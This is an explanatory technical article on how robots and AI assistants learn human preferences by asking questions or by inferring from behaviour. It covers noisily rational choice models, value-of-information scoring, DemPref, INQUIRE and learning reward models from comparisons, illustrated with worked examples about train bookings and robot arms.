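# Asking People What They Want Versus Inferring It from Their Behavior

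## What it means to ask and what it means to infer

Software that acts for a person needs some idea of what the person wants. It can ask the person, which researchers call active elicitation. It can also infer what the person wants from behavior it never requested, such as purchases, clicks and changed settings, which they call passive inference. Economists make a related distinction between stated preference, what people say they want, and revealed preference, what their choices suggest they want. Robots, recommender systems and language-model assistants use both kinds of evidence, and their designers have to decide when a question is worth the person's time.

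Suppose a traveller writes "get me to Leeds on Friday" to an assistant that books train tickets, and two trains run that day, a cheap slow one and a fast expensive one. The assistant can infer which one the traveller wants from their last booking. This takes no effort from the traveller, but that booking may not reflect what they want now, because an employer may have paid for it or the cheap train may have sold out. The assistant can instead ask "cheap or fast?", which addresses the choice directly but interrupts the traveller, who may answer in a hurry and later regret it.

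A reward function assigns numerical scores to outcomes to represent what a person wants. The machine isn't given the person's reward function, so it keeps a probability distribution, called a belief, over what the person may want. The prior is the belief before a piece of evidence arrives, and the posterior is the belief afterwards. Three kinds of evidence are common in this field. A demonstration is an example of the person performing the task. A comparison query shows the person two or more options and asks which they prefer. In a correction, the person changes or objects to something the machine has already done.

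*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives an example in which asking can reveal a preference that behavior leaves unclear. A person teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee by demonstrating the motion. The person carefully steers the mug clear of a laptop but pays little attention to how close it passes to people. The robot can infer from the demonstrations that it should avoid the laptop, but not how far it should stay from people. More demonstrations from the same distracted teacher may well not help. The robot can instead ask directly, by showing the teacher two motions side by side that differ mainly in their distance from a person.

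### Everything as a choice from a set

For years, researchers wrote separate algorithms for learning from demonstrations, answers and corrections. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one model covers all three. In each case, the person picks from a set of options and tends to pick one with a high reward. To apply the model, a designer has to specify what the options were and which machine behavior each one stands for. Jeon and colleagues call this mapping from options to behaviors the grounding function.

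| What the person does | Options the person chose from | Where the options come from |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a comparison query | The behaviors on display | The machine picks them |
| Gives a demonstration | Every way the person could have done the task | The machine has to assume them |
| Corrects a robot's motion | Every push the person could have given | The robot's own motion is the starting point, and the machine assumes the rest |
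| Switches the robot off | Off, or letting it carry on | The robot's planned motion is one of the two |

The off switch shows why the grounding function matters, since pressing a button has no reward of its own. Pressing it stands for whatever the robot had done so far, followed by standing still, and leaving it alone stands for the motion the robot was about to finish. The robot can then treat a press as a comparison between two motions and learn from it for next time. On this view, even shoes lined up by a front door count as evidence, because somebody could have left them in a heap. The scheme is still in use. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and treats a correction as a comparison between the corrected motion and the original one.

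People do not always pick the best option, so the model needs room for error. The usual choice is the noisily rational choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality. If $C$ is the set of options and $r(c)$ is the reward of the behavior that option $c$ stands for, the probability that the person picks $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person comes closer to always picking the best option. In between, big mistakes are rarer than small ones. After seeing a choice, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made this choice, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.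 For several choices, it multiplies the prior by the probability of each choice, provided that the choices are independent given the reward function.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential formula by assuming that a person settles for "good enough" and falls short of the best reward by some average amount. Among all the choice patterns with that shortfall, the exponential one has the highest entropy, so it builds in no further assumptions. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, instead relies on the key assumption that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards, not on what else is available. That assumption fails when some options are near-copies. Pitis's example is a set of eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability and the one distinct reply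 9%, only because there are ten paraphrases. Demonstrations seem vulnerable to this problem, since the possible motions of a robot arm include endless near-copies. A comparison between two distinct options mostly avoids it. But with only two options, Pitis's argument no longer shows that the formula must be exponential, so for pairwise questions the formula is more of a convention.

Pitis points out that we can infer only the product of $\beta$ and the reward scale from someone's choices. A claim that someone "has a high $\beta$" is therefore meaningful only once the reward scale is fixed. If the right train is worth 10 to the traveller and the wrong one 0, and the traveller names the right one 80% of the time, then $\beta$ is about 0.14. If the same trains are scored 1 and 0, $\beta$ is about 1.4, although the traveller has not changed.

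A single $\beta$ for everything a person does is also crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training language models from human comparisons, proposes a different value for each answer, based on how reliable that answer is likely to be. Merker and colleagues go further and give each feature of the task its own coefficient. In the coffee example, a coefficient near zero for distance to people means that the teacher was not paying attention to that distance, which keeps the robot from treating carelessness as a preference.

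### Who picks the set

In this framework, asking and watching differ in how the options are set. The machine sets them when it asks, so it has the full list, but when it watches, they depend on the person's circumstances and it has to infer which ones the person was aware of.

An observer who misjudges which options a person considered can badly misread what that person wants. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because it was the only one the shopper noticed. The shelf also held a plainer, cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts.

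Freedman and colleagues tested how often a wrong guess like this does real damage in small simulated grid worlds, where they gave the simulated person and the robot different sets of options. For every type of mismatch, the median loss was zero, because the robot's belief shifted but not far enough to make it pick a worse route. Average losses were higher, especially when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best option was one that the robot considered and the person did not. Losses there could be ten times larger than in the most similar types, and in the extreme case the robot came to believe the opposite of the truth. One simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people often do, and so took a long route through lava. The robot assumed that this person had considered a lava-free route and rejected it. These are toy worlds, but the pattern is worrying for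 passive inference because most wrong guesses do no harm, so a designer may see no sign of trouble before a harmful one.

Asking removes that guess. A shopper with both packets in hand can easily compare them. But the machine can learn only about the options it shows, and it can show just a few. A person giving a demonstration chooses from a range of possibilities too large for any machine to list, and one good demonstration rules out far more reward functions than one answer to a two-way question. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were more useful at first, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later, for fine-tuning. The simulated people never made mistakes, so the result shows how much information each kind of evidence can provide, not how well real people supply it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*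 (2020) gives some theoretical support for starting with demonstrations, with a proof that choosing questions after demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order.

Some methods fall between asking and watching. A machine that requests a demonstration chooses the task but doesn't specify the options. If it instead acts and waits for a correction, it offers one option, its own behavior, and leaves the person to come up with the others.

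Whoever picks the options can also steer what the person thinks about. Before each pair of motions, the robot in Merker and colleagues' study could name the feature it was uncertain about and ask the person to focus on it. With 12 participants, this made the learned reward more accurate and lowered the workload they reported. But in simulations where only one feature was uncertain, the focused answers helped quickly at first and then stopped helping, because they gave no information about how to weigh that feature against the others. One human participant raised the same problem, saying they were unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

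### How much a question is worth

If the machine gets to pick the question, it needs a way to score questions. Two scores are common.

Expected information gain measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the machine's uncertainty. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, written $H$, which is 1 bit for an even split between two possibilities and 0 for certainty. If $b$ is the current belief and $b_y$ the belief after answer $y$, the gain from question $q$ is

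$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(b) - \sum_y P(y)\, H(b_y)$$

This measure favors questions whose answers the machine can't predict but the person is sure of. It is zero when the machine can already predict the answer with certainty, and low when the person can only answer at random.

Value of information measures how much an answer is expected to improve the outcome of the machine's decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set it out for language-model assistants. Let $V(b)$ be the expected worth of the best action under belief $b$. Then

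$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The assistant should ask only if the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the time, effort or annoyance that the question causes, measured in the same units. Dong and colleagues tested this idea on guessing games where naming the right animal was worth 1 and the right disease 10. An assistant equally unsure about an animal and a disease has ten times as much reason to ask about the disease, even though the information gain is the same.

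In the train example, suppose the assistant is 70% sure that the traveller wants the cheap train. If a right booking is worth 10 and a wrong one 0, booking the cheap train without asking is worth 7 on average. A perfect answer from the traveller would raise that to 10, so the answer is worth 3.

Suppose instead that the traveller's answer is right 80% of the time, whichever train the traveller wants. If the answer is "cheap", the assistant books the cheap train, as it would have done anyway. If the answer is "fast", the probability that the traveller wants the cheap train and misspoke is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that the traveller wants the fast one is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The fast train is now more likely to be right, so the assistant books it. The assistant therefore follows the answer either way, is right 80% of the time, and earns 8, which makes the answer worth 1.

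If the answer is right only 70% of the time, the two probabilities after "fast" are 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.3 × 0.7. These are equal, so the assistant gains nothing by switching, and the answer is worth 0. Its expected information gain is still about 0.10 bits, because the assistant's belief in "cheap" rises to 84% if the answer is "cheap" and falls to 50% if it is "fast".

The same steps give a general rule. Call the assistant's current confidence in its best option $p$, the accuracy of the answer $a$, and the difference in worth between a right and a wrong booking the stake. An answer that contradicts the assistant should change its mind only if $(1-p)\,a$ is greater than $p\,(1-a)$, which simplifies to $a > p$. In that case the assistant follows the answer and is right with probability $a$ instead of $p$. Otherwise it does what it was going to do. So for two options and symmetric errors,

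$$\text{value of asking} = \text{stake} \times \max(0,\; a - p)$$

There is no point in asking someone whose answer would be less reliable than the machine's own best guess. The guess can be more reliable even when the question is about the person's own wishes, because people misread questions and click the wrong button, and a machine with a long record of someone's choices can quite easily reach 90% confidence.

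### Where information and value part ways

*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows exactly when the two scores agree. The paper is about how a program should allocate its computing time, but the same mathematics applies to questions put to a person. If the machine must report a probability for each possibility and is scored by a logarithmic rule, information gain equals the value of the answer. If it must pick the right option, the value is the expected rise in its confidence in the best option. The train rule is the two-option case of this second rule. By the machine's own estimate, an answer's value is never negative, because the machine can always ignore it.

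The most informative question can be worth much less than another question the assistant could ask. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether the traveller prefers a window or an aisle seat, and getting it right is worth 0.1. There is also a 10% chance, given what the assistant knows, that "Friday" meant Friday of next week, and getting the day right is worth 10. If both questions would be answered perfectly, the seat question yields one bit of information and is worth 0.05, while the day question yields about 0.47 bits and is worth 1. An assistant that maximizes information would ask about the seat, even though the answer is worth a twentieth as much. Tuisov proves that this fraction can be arbitrarily small. However, an answer that carries very little information can't be worth much, at least when the possible loss is bounded.

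The same thing happens when robots learn reward functions. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) observe that many different settings of a reward function lead to the same behavior. Questions that distinguish between those settings score well on information but don't change what the robot does. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, make the same criticism of recommender systems, where often only a small part of the information affects what to recommend. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extend the criticism to language-model assistants. They model these assistants as players in an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share one reward function that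 only the person knows at the start.

People still use information gain mostly because it takes less computation. Calculating the value of a question requires finding the best action after every possible answer, and Vendrov and colleagues note that doing this for every pair of items in a catalog of millions is infeasible without approximations. Information gain also makes sense when nobody knows yet which decisions the learned reward function will be used for.

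A subtler point in its favor is that the formula for value given above accounts for only the next question. For the traveller whose answers are right 70% of the time, one answer is worth 0, but two answers with independent errors are together worth 0.84, because two answers of "fast" are enough to overturn the assistant's first guess. The 0.10 bits from one answer are therefore useful, but only in combination with another answer. Tuisov warns more generally that a step can have no value on its own and still make a later step valuable.

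### Watching first, then asking

Suppose the assistant can also see one past booking, and that such a booking matches what the traveller wants now 75% of the time. The same rule applies to watching as to asking. Because 75% is higher than the assistant's 70% confidence, it should follow the past booking. Watching alone then yields 7.5, compared with 8.0 for asking alone.

Combining asking with inference does better than either alone. In 60% of cases the past booking was the cheap train, which raises the assistant's confidence that the user wants the cheap train to 87.5%. An answer that is right 80% of the time cannot improve on that, so the assistant books without asking and earns 8.75 on average. In the other 40% the past booking was the fast train, and the assistant is only 56% confident that the user wants the fast train. Asking then raises its average earnings by 10 × (0.80 − 0.5625),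 or about 2.4, so it asks, follows the answer and earns 8.0. The overall average is 0.6 × 8.75 + 0.4 × 8.0 = 8.45.

| What the assistant does | Expected worth | Questions per booking |
|---|---|---|
| Books the cheap train at once | 7.0 | 0 |
| Follows the past choice | 7.5 | 0 |
| Asks, ignoring the past choice | 8.0 | 1 |
| Checks the past choice, and asks only if it was the fast train | 8.45 | 0.4 |

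Watching the traveller improves the outcome here and also shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose a question causes the traveller 2 units of annoyance. With no past booking to look at, the assistant should not ask, because the answer is worth only 1 unit. After seeing a past booking of the fast train, it should ask, because the booking has made it less sure what the traveller wants, which raises the value of the answer above 2 units.

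The example makes assumptions that often fail in real cases. It has two options and a single stake, so the assistant can decide by confidence alone. That simple rule would no longer apply if taking the slow, cheap train when the fast one was needed meant missing a job interview, an outcome worth −40. The assistant should then book the fast train even if it is 70% sure that the traveller wants the cheap one.

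It also assumes that the assistant knows the error rates. If answers are right 60% of the time but the assistant believes they are right 80% of the time, it will follow them and earn 6 on average, less than the 7 it would have earned without asking. An answer is guaranteed to have non-negative value only if the assistant knows how accurate the person's answers are.

The last assumption is that errors in the past choice and in the answer are independent. Suppose the traveller, when asked, just names the train they took last time. If they booked the fast train before and now answer "fast", the assistant is 84% confident. It should still be only 56% confident, because the answer added no information. The average falls back to 7.5, the same as for watching alone, and the traveller gets no benefit from answering a question in 40% of cases.

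## A robot arm taught by demonstration and then by questions

DemPref teaches a robot first from demonstrations and then from comparison queries. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* later added a better way to choose questions, a rule for when to stop, and a proof that demonstrations should come first. In the main test, people taught a Fetch, a mobile robot with a seven-jointed arm, to reach for a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper close to the table.

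In DemPref, designers describe each motion by a handful of features. For the Fetch, these were the gripper's average distance from the goal, its average height above the table and its average distance from the block. The reward of a motion $\xi$ is a weighted sum of its features, $w \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. The designers therefore choose in advance which features might matter, and the robot only has to learn the weights $w$.

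### The algorithm

The person first steers the arm through the task, in this case from a keyboard. The researchers call this passive data because the robot has no say in what the person shows, although somebody did request the demonstration. From the set of demonstrations $D$, the robot forms its starting belief over the weights:

$$b_0(w) \propto P(w)\, \exp\Big(\beta_D\, w \cdot \sum_{\xi \in D} \Phi(\xi)\Big)$$

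Here $P(w)$ is the prior, which is uniform in the experiments, and $\beta_D$ is the rationality coefficient for demonstrations.

As a shortcut, DemPref's formula leaves out the denominator that the noisily rational choice model uses to calculate the probability of a demonstration. That denominator adds up everything else the person could have done, and it changes with $w$. Without it, the robot doesn't have to compare the demonstration with an endless set of alternatives, but the belief then favors weights under which the demonstration scores highly, even if other motions would score higher still.

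The robot then picks two motions and shows them to the person, who names the better one. The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule and repeats the process until no question is worth asking.

It picks questions greedily, looking for the best next question and ignoring the ones after that. Planning the best whole sequence is computationally intractable in general.

### A question with two identical options

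The original DemPref chose its questions by volume removal, then a leading method. If $P(y)$ is the robot's predicted probability of answer $y$, volume removal picks the question $q$ with the highest

$$V(q) = 1 - \sum_y P(y)^2$$

A question with two options can score at most 1/2, and it reaches that score when both answers are equally likely. This sensibly favors questions whose answers the robot can't already predict, but in *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out a flaw. If the robot shows the same motion twice, the person can only pick at random, so both answers are equally likely and the question gets the top score.

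Volume removal measures how much probability an answer removes before Bayes' rule rescales the belief. A random answer halves the probability of every candidate $w$, so it appears informative, but rescaling then restores the original probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues explain that volume removal had still worked well in earlier studies because the search usually got stuck on another question before it found the useless one.

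Less extreme versions of the problem are more likely in practice. A car might have learned only that its owner wants to merge at between 20 and 30 mph. To split that range evenly, it would ask whether they prefer 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which hardly anyone could answer reliably.

The later version of DemPref uses expected information gain instead. The gain has an equivalent form that shows why it avoids such questions:

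$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid w)\big]$$

The term $H(y)$ is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The subtracted term is the person's own uncertainty when answering, averaged over the weights they might have. Two identical motions score 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to each of two motions being the better one, and $\beta = 1$. If their rewards differ by 0.1, the person picks the better one 52.5% of the time and the answer provides about 0.002 bits of information. If they differ by 3, the person picks the better one 95% of the time and the answer provides about 0.72 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the same top score.

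Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods, information gain and volume removal, with people. Fifteen participants answered questions in two simulated tasks, driving on a highway and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 did so with the physical Fetch robot. Each answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, without knowing which was which. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported fewer pairs that they could not tell apart with information gain, and after seeing the best motion under each learned reward function, they preferred the one from information gain. The two methods take about the same amount of computation, so there is little reason to choose volume removal.

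The formula treats a question as easy, though, only if one motion has a much higher reward than the other. It doesn't account for whether the difference is hard to see on a screen, or whether the person has to weigh a safer path against a lower one. An "about equal" button helps when the choice is close. In simulations, it reduced wrong answers under both methods, and learning was still faster with information gain in all four tasks tested.

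### When to stop asking

Each question has a cost $c(q)$, and DemPref stops when $\text{EIG}(q) - c(q)$ is negative for every available question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* gives a proof that this is the best time to stop. Answers overlap in what they reveal, so the expected information gain from a series of questions is at most the sum of the gains expected from each if the robot asked it now. If every question's cost now exceeds its expected gain, the total cost of any series also exceeds its expected gain.

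The argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance. But DemPref picks each question after hearing the last answer, and one answer can make another question more informative than any question was at the start. Suppose a person firmly wants a mug to pass either near or far from one of two objects, a laptop or a phone. The robot doesn't know which object matters or whether the person wants the mug near it or far from it. Asking "near or far from the laptop?" gains 0.5 bits, because the person answers firmly if the laptop matters and at random otherwise. Asking "which object matters?" also gains 0.5 bits if people answer it correctly 89% of the time. If every question carries a penalty of 0.6 bits, the robot stops at once under the rule. Yet it could ask which object matters and then ask "near or far?" about that object, which would gain 0.5 + 0.89 = 1.39 bits, more than the total penalty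 of 1.2 bits.

The stopping rule can therefore end the questioning too early. Bıyık and colleagues had also claimed that choosing questions greedily is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. The later paper drops that claim because the guarantee would require that the expected gain from a question never rise as answers come in. The proof of the stopping rule requires the same property.

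The researchers tested the rule on simulated people in four tasks, with a penalty that was lower for pairs of motions differing mainly in one feature. They set the constant in that penalty using 100 simulated people and tested it on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total penalty was highest. That is encouraging, but a designer would still have to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, and bits do not measure how much better the robot will do its job.

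### Does the demonstration have to come first?

The theorem on order holds that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. Call the answers $y^*$ if the robot chose its questions after seeing the demonstrations $D$, and $\tilde{y}$ if it chose them before. The proof compares the total information about $w$:

$$I(w; D) + I(w; y^* \mid D) \;\ge\; I(w; D) + I(w; \tilde{y} \mid D)$$

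The left side is what the robot learns with demonstrations first, and the right side is what it learns with questions first. The demonstrations contribute the same amount to both. This assumes that the person would give the same demonstrations before or after the questions, and that demonstrations and answers depend only on $w$ and chance. A person who has just watched the robot's proposals might well demonstrate differently. The theorem also assumes that the model of the demonstrator is correct.

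The remaining claim is that questions chosen using the demonstrations $D$ are at least as informative as questions chosen without them. This is true by definition for a single question, because the robot picks the most informative question given $D$, but it can be false for a series of questions chosen greedily.

Suppose a robot carrying coffee is trying to learn whether its owner wants the mug kept away from the laptop, and whether they want it kept away from people. Each preference is 50% likely. The robot can ask two questions, and the owner answers without error. Each question offers a slow, careful motion and a fast one, and the owner picks the fast one unless it passes close to something they want the mug kept away from. The fast motion passes close to the laptop in the laptop question, to a person in the people question, and to both in the combined question.

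Without a demonstration, the robot would gain 1 bit of information from asking about the laptop, 1 bit from asking about people, and 0.81 bits from the combined question. It therefore asks the two separate questions and learns both preferences.

Now suppose the owner first gives a demonstration that passes close to both the laptop and a person. Demonstrators steer clear of a thing 70% of the time if they care about it and 30% of the time if they don't, so the robot's confidence that the owner cares falls to 30% for each. The combined question now gains almost exactly 1 bit and each separate question gains 0.88, so a greedy robot asks the combined question. If the owner chooses the slow motion, the robot uses its one remaining question to ask about, for example, the laptop. If the owner cares about the laptop, the robot never finds out whether they care about people too. This happens 30% of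 the time after such a demonstration.

The example fits the theorem's assumptions, so the theorem is wrong for greedy questions once there are two. It holds for a robot that plans the whole series of questions, because that robot could always ask the ones it would have asked without the demonstration. The loss in this example is small, since the greedy robot still learns 1.93 of the 2 bits when the demonstration comes first, averaged over every demonstration the owner might give.

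Simulations also suggest that the order of the demonstration and the questions matters only a little. In four tasks with 100 runs each, the researchers gave the robot one flawless demonstration before 15 questions, after them, or not at all. Giving the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better than giving it last. Leaving it out was much worse, especially during the first few questions.

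### What one demonstration saves

Palan and colleagues measured how many fewer questions the robot needed after a demonstration. They simulated people with known weights in a driving task, a moon-landing game and the Fetch task, and tracked how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. One demonstration and 10 questions produced as close a match as 30 questions alone in the driving task, 35 in the landing game and 20 in the Fetch task. These runs used volume removal to choose the questions, so the demonstration may have helped partly because the questions were weak.

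More demonstrations did not always help. Three did better than one in the landing game and, early on, in the driving task. With the Fetch, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the demonstrations, since the arm is harder to control than a car or a lander. In the formula for the starting belief, each demonstration adds to the sum in the exponent, so the belief becomes more concentrated with every one, even if they are all misleading. The questions then have to correct the belief before they can refine it. The researchers settled on a single demonstration as the reliable choice.

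In another version, the demonstration stays on screen as an extra option. The person ranks it alongside two new motions, and the winner stays for the next round. When the demonstration was poor, 10 of these questions were as effective as about 20 ordinary ones in the landing game. In the driving task, more than 25 ordinary questions were not enough to match them. The benefit was smaller when the demonstration was good.

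Palan and colleagues had 15 participants train the physical Fetch in two ways. For inverse reinforcement learning, the standard approach, they gave five demonstrations and answered no questions. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The researchers chose those numbers because the two methods had worked about equally well with them when the teacher was simulated. Each participant then watched robots trained on the two learned reward functions attempt the task with the objects rearranged.

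Participants judged that the DemPref robot did the task better, and more of them wanted to use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). In many cases the robot trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal. It had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, and in one test layout the block stood closer to the robot than it had during training. Many participants also struggled with the keyboard controls. The study is therefore good evidence that questions can make up for clumsy demonstrations, but it provides little evidence about tasks that people can demonstrate well.

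People did not rate DemPref as easier to use, however (p = 0.297), even though it asked them for one demonstration instead of five. The robot needed about 45 seconds to compute each question, or about 11 minutes in total, and several participants complained about the wait. One found the purpose of the comparisons hard to understand. The robot chose its questions by volume removal, and choosing them by information gain might have made them easier. But neither paper tested the full combination of demonstrations, information gain and the stopping rule on people.

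### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A demonstration can also mislead the robot when the person handles the arm well but focuses on only part of the task. DemPref treats all features alike, so a distance the person ignored affects the starting belief as much as one they carefully controlled.

Merker and colleagues correct the robot's belief before it asks its first question. The robot sorts the features into three groups: those the teacher controlled well, those the teacher neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. It looks for signs of control and neglect in the demonstrations, and it asks a language model ten times per feature whether the feature matters for the task. It then keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-controlled features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and pulls the weights of the irrelevant ones toward zero. Most of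 the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about them without further instruction.

They tested this in two simulated scenes, an arm carrying a sharp utensil near a stove and an arm carrying coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, and the simulated teacher neglected one or two of the relevant features, for a total of 20 configurations. The score was the true reward of the motions the robot ranked highest. Compared with ordinary preference learning from the same 10 demonstrations, the corrected belief scored 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the teacher had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

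The correction can do harm if the robot sorts the features wrongly. When it classed a well-controlled feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and had to ask questions to recover the same information.

The study tested four conditions with 12 people: the correction alone, the robot's requests to focus on a named feature alone, both together, and neither. Each person answered 20 questions under each condition. The correction and the requests each raised the true reward of the robot's choices by a similar amount, and using both raised it more. The requests lowered workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale, but the correction did not change it. Participants ranked the four conditions but did not clearly prefer any of them.

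The set-up favored the method. The researchers told participants what the robot should care about, a simulated teacher supplied the demonstrations, and the robot received the correct sorting of features. The study shows that people can convey an assigned goal more accurately with this method. Their own wishes may be vaguer, and a robot in a kitchen would have to sort the features itself.

Merker and colleagues also asked whether answering questions is less work than giving more demonstrations. They compared their participants with 12 people from an earlier study, who had physically guided a robot arm to correct what it had learned. Physical demand was 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but with so few people that difference could be due to chance, and it almost disappeared once they left out physical demand.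 Together with the ease ratings in the DemPref study, this suggests that questions reduce physical effort more than mental effort.

A physical robot arm carried a knife near a stove and a cat. After 10 questions, the arm using the corrected belief kept the knife well away from the cat. With ordinary preference learning, it carried the knife much closer, because its initial belief came from demonstrations that had neglected the cat, and 10 well-chosen questions were not enough to correct that belief.

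### Choosing between kinds of feedback

DemPref fixes the order, with demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards. *INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, lets the robot choose at every step which kind of feedback to request. It can ask for a demonstration, a comparison, a correction to a motion it proposes, or a yes or no to that motion. INQUIRE finds the best request of each kind, then makes the one with the highest expected information gain under the robot's current belief.

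In the three simulated tasks where demonstrations were available, INQUIRE usually asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. Nobody had programmed that order, so the result is stronger evidence for DemPref's approach than the theorem is. In the moon-landing game, INQUIRE sometimes went back for another demonstration. In a fourth task without demonstrations, its first 14 to 18 requests were for corrections and the rest were for comparisons.

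The flexibility helped most when the robot had to start every request from the same position. A second demonstration from there is likely to be almost the same as the first, so the robot learns very little from it. INQUIRE switched to other types of query, whereas the version of DemPref in the comparison always collected three demonstrations first. That version also used volume removal, so the result doesn't show how INQUIRE would compare with the improved DemPref.

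INQUIRE can also take effort into account. Fitzgerald and colleagues assigned an effort score of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no answer, and the robot then asked many more yes-or-no questions. These scores were illustrative. The method divides the information gain by the logarithm of the score, so a demonstration with four times the score of a yes-or-no answer counts as less than twice the effort. A designer who measured effort in minutes would probably want to divide by the minutes themselves.

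All the teachers in these experiments were simulated and always gave the best response they could find. INQUIRE also treated people as equally reliable at every kind of feedback. That is hard to believe given the keyboard demonstrations in the DemPref study. Fitzgerald and colleagues note that errors also differ in kind. A slightly clumsy demonstration is still roughly right, while a mistaken "no" is the opposite of the correct answer. With realistic error rates for each kind of feedback, the robot might choose quite differently.

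DemPref, INQUIRE, and the method of Merker and colleagues all require someone to list the relevant features beforehand. If nobody listed the angle of a chair leg, no comparison can teach the robot to hold the leg upright. Mehta and Losey's method, described in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), needs no such list. It trains a neural network to score the person's demonstrations and corrections above slightly altered versions of the same motions, and to agree with the person's rankings. People can give the feedback in any order. In simulations and a user study, the method learned manipulation tasks more accurately than existing methods, particularly tasks that the robot's designers had not foreseen.

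### Questions that show what the robot has learned

People also judge what a robot has learned by the questions it asks. Suppose a robot putting away dishes has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The most informative question might show a low motion that stacks the dishes and a high one that leaves them in the wrong place. The person sees the second motion and concludes that the robot still hasn't learned to stack.

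Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, add a second term to the score of a question, so that the robot considers both information gain and how well the question would convey what it has and hasn't learned. Their model assumes that people judge this from the last few questions, thinking the robot is unsure about a feature if it varies between the options and has learned it if it stays the same. In an online survey, 50 people watched questions designed to be revealing and correctly inferred which features the robot was unsure about.

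In simulations, the robot learned about as slowly from questions chosen only to reveal its progress as from random questions. Questions chosen only to give the robot information showed simulated people no more about its progress than random ones did. Questions chosen by a score combining both goals did well on both counts. However, the simulated people interpreted questions exactly as the robot's model assumed, so the studies with real people are stronger evidence.

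In one study, 10 people taught a Fetch robot three tasks with eight questions each. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than purely informative ones, but saw no significant difference in what the robot finally learned.

Another 10 people could stop whenever they thought the robot was ready, which on the dish-stacking task it usually was after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants never became confident enough to stop and answered all twelve, but with the combined questions they stopped after about six. A stopping rule like DemPref's would not help people who don't believe the robot has learned. The combined questions from Habibian and colleagues gave them a reason to believe it, with almost no loss in the robot's learning.

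The same participants taught the robot a sorting task in which the researchers had secretly prevented it from learning which cup to pick up. When the robot asked the combined questions, participants recognized that it had learned which shelf to use but not which cup to pick up. When it asked purely informative questions, they were unsure whether it had learned either.

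## Choosing which comparisons to request when training a model

The robot arm in DemPref had three weights to learn and one teacher who answered 15 questions. When developers train game-playing programs and language models on human preferences, the reward function is a neural network with no list of features, and people answer hundreds or thousands of comparison queries. Developers have to decide whether to ask for comparisons at all, and then whether to pick them carefully or draw them at random. There is a strong case for asking, but careful picking has surprisingly little support, given how much it helped the robot arm.

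### How a program learns from comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. The program starts untrained and tries different actions. A person watches pairs of clips of its behavior, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these answers, and the program adjusts its behavior to increase the predicted reward. The person then compares clips of the new behavior, and the cycle repeats.

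The reward model uses the noisily rational choice model, and a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment in it. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes get even obvious comparisons wrong.

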